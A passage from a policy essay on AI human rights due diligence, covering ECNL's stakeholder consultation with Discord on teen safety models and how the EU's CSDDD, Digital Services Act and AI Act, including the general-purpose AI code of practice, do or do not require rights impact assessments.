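Engineers often want to meet outsiders but cannot. ECNL and SocietyInside write that many are stuck in separate teams, or work at companies where only the public policy staff may speak to outside groups. At Discord, ECNL worked directly with engineering and product teams and found them excited about the contact, which led to franker conversations about technical limits. Lindsey Andersen of the consultancy BSR says in the framework that the staff who run a consultation may not belong to the product team, so they lose touch once it ends and cannot tell participants what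 became of their advice. ECNL and SocietyInside want companies to authorise engineers to take part and to reward them for it.

ECNL had this access because senior people supported it. The framework attributes much of the trial's success to Discord's Chief Legal Officer and Senior Director of Policy. Discord's policy staff therefore helped outsiders reach its engineers, whereas policy staff at many companies keep them away. Such access is fragile because it depends on a few executives who may leave or change their minds. One trial cannot show how common this is.

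ECNL found that starting at the design stage gave it the most influence but left it with less concrete information to give participants, because there was no product yet. Early involvement also makes the influence harder to prove afterwards. An Amsterdam resident can look for the stickers on a scan bike, but a teenager who advised Discord cannot compare its eventual model with the one it would have built without the advice.

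A lack of money limits what sympathetic staff can do. Wisniak told Hendrix that trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on platforms, tend to be underfunded, as do policy and human rights teams. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, similarly cited "chronic underinvestment in user safety" after workshops with 33 moderation practitioners from companies and civil society. Wisniak advises platforms to draw on the knowledge of civil society, journalists and academics. This could shift the cost onto groups with even less money, and Wisniak's webinar slides list a lack of resources among the reasons affected communities are left out. Paying civil society groups as well as individuals, as the framework recommends, would partly solve the problem.

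Wisniak has said little publicly about working inside the industry. The Hendrix interview mentions Twitter only as a former employer. Rappler's *How Musk Twitter takeover could endanger vulnerable users* quotes Wisniak, who had left the company in August 2022, on the staff cuts that followed Elon Musk's purchase. Wisniak warned that the risk was "especially acute" for users in the Global Majority and in conflict zones, but this warning concerns the cuts and doesn't describe what the job taught. There is even less on record about the Partnership on AI, where little beyond Wisniak's role is public.

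In TheWrap's *Twitter’s Human Rights Lawyer Says Elon Musk Axed the Entire Human Rights Team*, Shannon Raj Singh, another former Twitter employee, said that the company had cut the whole team, whose work included putting the UNGPs into practice. A new owner could therefore, within days, remove the staff on whom due diligence depended.

### Did Discord's trial have a visible impact?

ECNL's *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* (2025) says that a trustworthy evaluation includes publishing all commitments, findings and next steps. Discord has met part of this standard. It published general findings and, according to ECNL and SocietyInside, committed at the end of the trial to build the feedback into its products and report the changes. In its own article, Discord was more cautious, writing that it was "actively reviewing these findings" to see how they might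 fit into its design process. It did not name a product change, a suggestion it had rejected or a date for reporting back. It said its policy team had started a dedicated AI safety workstream in 2024 to bring user and expert feedback into development early, but did not attribute this to the trial.

ECNL says that starting early let it influence "multiple product areas", but doesn't name them. As a small outside team, it "could only make recommendations", and it did not intend the trial as an audit. It promised to keep participants informed and to observe how Discord used their advice.

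Later publications do not identify any product change. The October 2025 framework repeats ECNL's promise to observe, and the December summary cites Discord to illustrate the value of early involvement. In early 2026 Discord announced a Teen Council of 10 to 12 members, aged 13 to 17, to inform its features and policies. The council fits the trial's emphasis on asking teenagers, but it is a further consultation and does not show the earlier participants what their advice achieved.

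Discord may well have changed its models. Products take time to develop, and a platform has good reason not to explain its detection methods to people who might evade them. But Discord could report, for example, that it had chosen warnings over automatic deletion because teenagers preferred them, without helping anyone harass others. Until it publishes something like this, the trial falls short on visible impact, which is meant to distinguish meaningful engagement from a well-run consultation. Amsterdam did better, perhaps partly because lights and stickers are cheap and easy to see.

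ECNL argues that a company doesn't have to be rich to do this well. It says every developer should spend in proportion to its revenue, and that smaller firms can find methods that suit them. But revenue is an incomplete guide, because a start-up with few sales can build a system that does serious harm. Under the UNGPs, a company's effort should also reflect the severity of its impact.

Companies' unwillingness is a bigger obstacle than cost. ECNL would like to repeat the exercise elsewhere, but says it cannot work with many AI developers because it believes they "cannot or would not meaningfully engage stakeholders". Discord volunteered, paid for the events and gave outsiders access to its engineering teams, but a company that doesn't want to do any of this can ignore the framework.

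## Turning due diligence into a legal duty in the EU

Wisniak wants the law to remove part of that choice. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* and in the interview with Hendrix, Wisniak asked lawmakers to make human rights impact assessments compulsory for companies that develop language models and for platforms that moderate with them. The companies would have to assess a system before deployment and throughout its use. Wisniak also asked for:

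- a legal duty on platforms to have people review a model's decisions, above all its removals;
- disclosure of how these models work and where platforms use them, with a notice to users when a model has acted on their posts;
- no law that obliges platforms to moderate with language models;
- no separate law on the subject, because the EU already has the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act.

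Hendrix could imagine a government, in the name of free expression, making AI compulsory in moderation by ordering platforms to use it to explain every decision. A deadline can also force platforms to use AI, even if the rule doesn't mention it. Wisniak objected to proposals that platforms remove problematic posts within an hour, because they would have to automate the work and would delete a lot of legitimate speech. The EU already has a one-hour deadline for terrorist content, though it starts only when an authority orders the removal of a particular item.

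Wisniak told Hendrix that the recommendations were brief because the research had focused on harms. ECNL had gone further in 2021, calling for due diligence laws that place binding duties on company directors. Because Wisniak wants no new law on moderation, much depends on what existing laws require.

### The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive

The closest thing to the UNGPs in EU law is *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD). It covers very large companies in every sector, and member states implement it through national laws.

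A company covered by the law first uses information it can reasonably obtain to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, then assesses those areas in depth. As under the UNGPs, it must act, track the results and report publicly, but it ranks harms by likelihood as well as severity. It must also help remedy the harms it caused and run a complaints procedure. National authorities can investigate, order changes and impose fines.

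The EU cut the law back before any company had to comply. A directive of April 2025 delayed the first deadlines. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of the Omnibus I package, made the substantive changes and entered into force on 18 March 2026.

| | Law of 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
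| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion in the EU |
| Duties begin | From July 2027, largest companies first | 26 July 2029 for all |
| Highest possible fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Liability to victims | An EU-wide rule | Left to national law |
| Last resort with a harmful business partner | End the relationship if the harm is severe | Suspend it |
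| Routine check on whether measures work | Every year | Every five years |

The change to liability matters most to victims. The 2024 law obliged every member state to let them claim damages from a company that had failed in its due diligence. Each state now decides whether such a company is liable, and if it is, the victim has a right to full compensation.

The EU also dropped a requirement that the liability rules apply even when foreign law governs the claim. In cross-border cases, courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, so a person harmed outside Europe may be unable to rely on a European duty. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges member states to create civil liability anyway, which the revised directive does not prevent. They have until July 2028 to pass their laws.

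### Harm that happens after the sale

Even the original law did not cover what customers do with a company's products, a weakness that matters especially for AI. A company must examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain includes suppliers who help to design, develop or make a product, but once the product leaves the company, it covers only partners who distribute, transport or store it on the company's behalf.

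This suits a clothing company, whose worst abuses are likely to be in its suppliers' factories, but it suits an AI developer badly. If a large developer sells biased hiring software to a thousand small employers, the discrimination happens in their offices, outside the developer's chain. If one very large employer uses the same software, the discrimination arises from that employer's own operations, and the employer may have to examine the developer as a supplier. The directive therefore applies to AI mainly through big buyers. It does not cover police use of facial recognition, because police forces are not companies.

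A lawyer could argue that when a developer runs an AI model on its own servers, each answer the model gives is part of the developer's own operations. Courts are unlikely to settle this soon, because no company has duties under the directive before 2029.

The directive also exempts sellers of surveillance technology from due diligence on the distribution of a controlled product once a government has authorised its export. The directive's main list of rights does not include freedom of expression. The directive can still cover it through the treaties it refers to, if a company can abuse the right, the abuse directly harms a protected interest and the company could reasonably have foreseen it.

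Campaigners had anticipated most of this. ECNL was one of 79 signatories of Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive must be strengthened*, a statement on technology first published in November 2022. It does not name Wisniak. The signatories wanted much lower size thresholds, technology on the list of high-impact sectors, every human right covered, and due diligence across the whole value chain, "especially in the downstream". They also wanted compulsory engagement with affected people and civil liability. The 2024 law included both in some form, but Omnibus I then removed the EU-wide liability rule and reduced the number of stages at which companies must consult.

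Support for covering downstream impacts extended beyond campaigners to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition whose members include large technology companies as well as academics, investors and civil society groups. In *GNI Expresses Support for the EU’s Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2023), it wrote that companies had shown a full value-chain approach to be "not only feasible, but essential". This is useful evidence against the claim that a seller cannot be expected to look at how customers use its products, though it does not show how many of the member companies would accept fines or lawsuits for failing to look.

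Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) added the practical argument that technology companies already have a continuing relationship with customers, because they send them software updates for years after a sale. This argument has limits, since a company can fix a security flaw without learning what the customer does with the product. A developer that hosts its own model can see much more of how it is used, while one that releases a model for anyone to download may see almost nothing. A sensible downstream duty would therefore require more of developers that host their own models.

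### Which AI companies remain covered

As of December 2026, these are the main groups that would have duties from July 2029, and those that would not:

- The largest American technology groups, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, are in scope because of their EU sales.
- Specialist developers from outside the EU, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are in scope if they turn over more than €1.5 billion in the EU for two years running. The number of people they employ makes no difference.
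- European developers must pass both the turnover test and the employee test. The software group SAP does. Mistral, the French model developer, employs far too few people.
- Large European banks, retailers and telecoms companies are in scope as users of AI.
- Small sellers of facial recognition or spyware are out, however dangerous the product.

The employee test poorly suits an industry in which a small staff can build a product that millions use. Under this test, a European developer could also match an American rival's sales without having any of the rival's duties.

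American companies may also end up exempt from the directive. Abdulla (2026), in *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms*, reported in August that the US government was pressing for the directive to cover only EU companies. García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, notes that the EU has already promised, in its Turnberry trade deal with the United States, that the directive will not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. If the EU agrees to the limit, the directive will apply to very few developers of foundation models.

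### What the DSA and the AI Act add

The other two laws cover companies based on different criteria. The DSA's obligations depend on the number of users, and the AI Act's depend on what a system is for or how powerful a model is.

| | Who assesses | Which harms count | Must affected people be heard? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDDD | Very large companies | Harm to human rights and the environment in operations and chain of activities | Yes, at three stages | A yearly statement |
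| DSA, systemic risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Illegal content, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and minors | No, only encouraged | Assessments and audits, with redactions |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | Harm to fundamental rights from one use of a high-risk system | No, only encouraged | A summary from public bodies, with exceptions for police and migration |
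| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Large-scale risks, including to fundamental rights | No | A summary of training data, and sometimes of safety reports |

The DSA is the most important of these laws for content moderation. The largest platforms must assess their risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how their moderation systems contribute to the risks, and independent auditors check the work. These duties have applied to the first platforms since 2023. The law therefore already requires the largest platforms to do something close to Wisniak's assessment before and during use.

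The DSA also partly meets Wisniak's other requests. Platforms must tell users whether software made the decision to remove a post. All but the smallest platforms must publish indicators of their software's accuracy, and may not let software alone decide appeals. But the law does not require a person to check a post before the platform deletes it. It also does not require a risk assessment from a platform with fewer than 45 million EU users, or from a developer that only supplies the language model.

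Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will supervise it and how people can complain. They must then notify the authorities. This duty is narrower than what Wisniak asks for, despite the similar name. A private company that uses AI to choose between job applicants normally doesn't have to carry out an assessment. The developer of the hiring tool must manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but nobody has to study the tool's effects on applicants at that company. Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

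Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

### ECNL and the code for general-purpose models

The AI Act could fill the gap upstream, because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include risks to fundamental rights. How they do so depends largely on a voluntary code of practice. Thirteen independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy groups, counted only 11% of participants as civil society and nearly half as industry.

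The third draft, in March 2025, required developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination to the optional list, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The drafters reasoned that a developer cannot know all the uses of its model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *EU’s general-purpose AI code*.

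ECNL set out its position that month in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories objected that developers would choose which risks to look for instead of investigating what their models might do. Outside assessors would then examine only the risks a developer had chosen, and companies further down the chain could be refused information about the rest. The signatories also argued that some risks to rights come from how a developer trains and fine-tunes a model. Wisniak's finding about "algorithmic monoculture" supports this, since only the developer can change a shared model for everyone.

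Politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president, they wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention".

The final code, delivered in July 2025, keeps the same four risks compulsory. Developers that sign must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have to do more only if they find one. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The code is better than the draft ECNL criticized, but it falls short of what ECNL asked for because the developer still judges whether a risk to rights is big enough to count. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did,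 although the Act still binds it. The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them against new models since August 2026 and will be able to enforce them against older ones from August 2027.

### Objections to compulsory due diligence

Cost was one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. The EU's legislators justified the higher thresholds by citing a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden", but they gave no figure. The European Commission currently lists two kinds of cost, running the process and fixing the problems found, and estimates neither. In a 2020 study for the Commission, Lise Smit and colleagues estimated the extra running costs at about 0.009% of revenue for large companies and less than 0.14% for small and medium-sized ones. Those figures are for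 due diligence in general and leave out the most expensive outcome for an AI company, giving up a product or a customer, which the law would have to cause sometimes to have much effect.

American business groups make the strongest objections on competitiveness. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), sent in November, they called the directive a threat to the American economy and to US sovereignty. The Commission answers that common rules put companies on an equal footing, and it reports that 70% of the businesses that responded to its consultation wanted EU action. Those businesses chose to respond, so they may not be typical. An equal footing also requires the rules to cover foreign companies that sell in Europe. If the EU exempts American firms, European companies will have a much stronger case that the law puts them at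 a disadvantage.

For most AI companies, the gaps between these laws are larger than the overlaps, but overlap is a real problem for a few. A company that runs a huge platform and builds its own models could have to assess much the same harm under the CSDDD, the DSA, the AI Act and data protection law. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre replies that the laws complement each other and that a company can combine the paperwork. Lawmakers have made some allowance for the overlap. Where the CSDDD conflicts with a more specific or more demanding EU law that has the same aims, the other law prevails, and an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act can build on one already done for data protection.

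The strongest objection is that companies will produce documents without changing what they do. The Global Network Initiative, which supported the directive, warned that "broad but shallow check-box exercises" could discourage companies from doing more ambitious work. Early experience with the DSA gives some grounds for concern. After the largest platforms published their first assessments in late 2024, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the reports showed little meaningful consultation and contained too little data to judge whether the platforms' measures worked.

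Under the CSDDD, authorities can fine a company for failing to act on a harm as well as for failing to report it. This is less effective for AI, because routine checks are five years apart and AI products change much faster. Companies must also check after any significant change, so the law's effect on AI will depend largely on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

### Scaling the duty to size and risk

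Most of these objections are weaker if the duty grows with the size of the company and the danger it poses. ECNL accepts that a small developer should spend less on engagement than a large one. The CSDDD adjusts what a company must do to the severity of the harm, but it applies only to companies above a certain size. That keeps costs down for small firms, but it also leaves out the small surveillance companies that ECNL and the other signatories were worried about in 2022. A short compulsory check for every developer and deployer, with a full assessment only where the check finds a risk of severe harm, would be closer to the UNGPs and would cost most firms little.

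The EU has left two openings for something like this. By July 2031 the Commission must report on whether to restore the old thresholds and whether to cover more companies in high-risk sectors. Member states can act sooner. The revised directive stops them from adding to the core due diligence duties generally or for an entire sector, but lets them set stricter rules for specific products, services or situations. A government could not use this exception to impose tougher due diligence on the whole technology industry, but it probably could for facial recognition.
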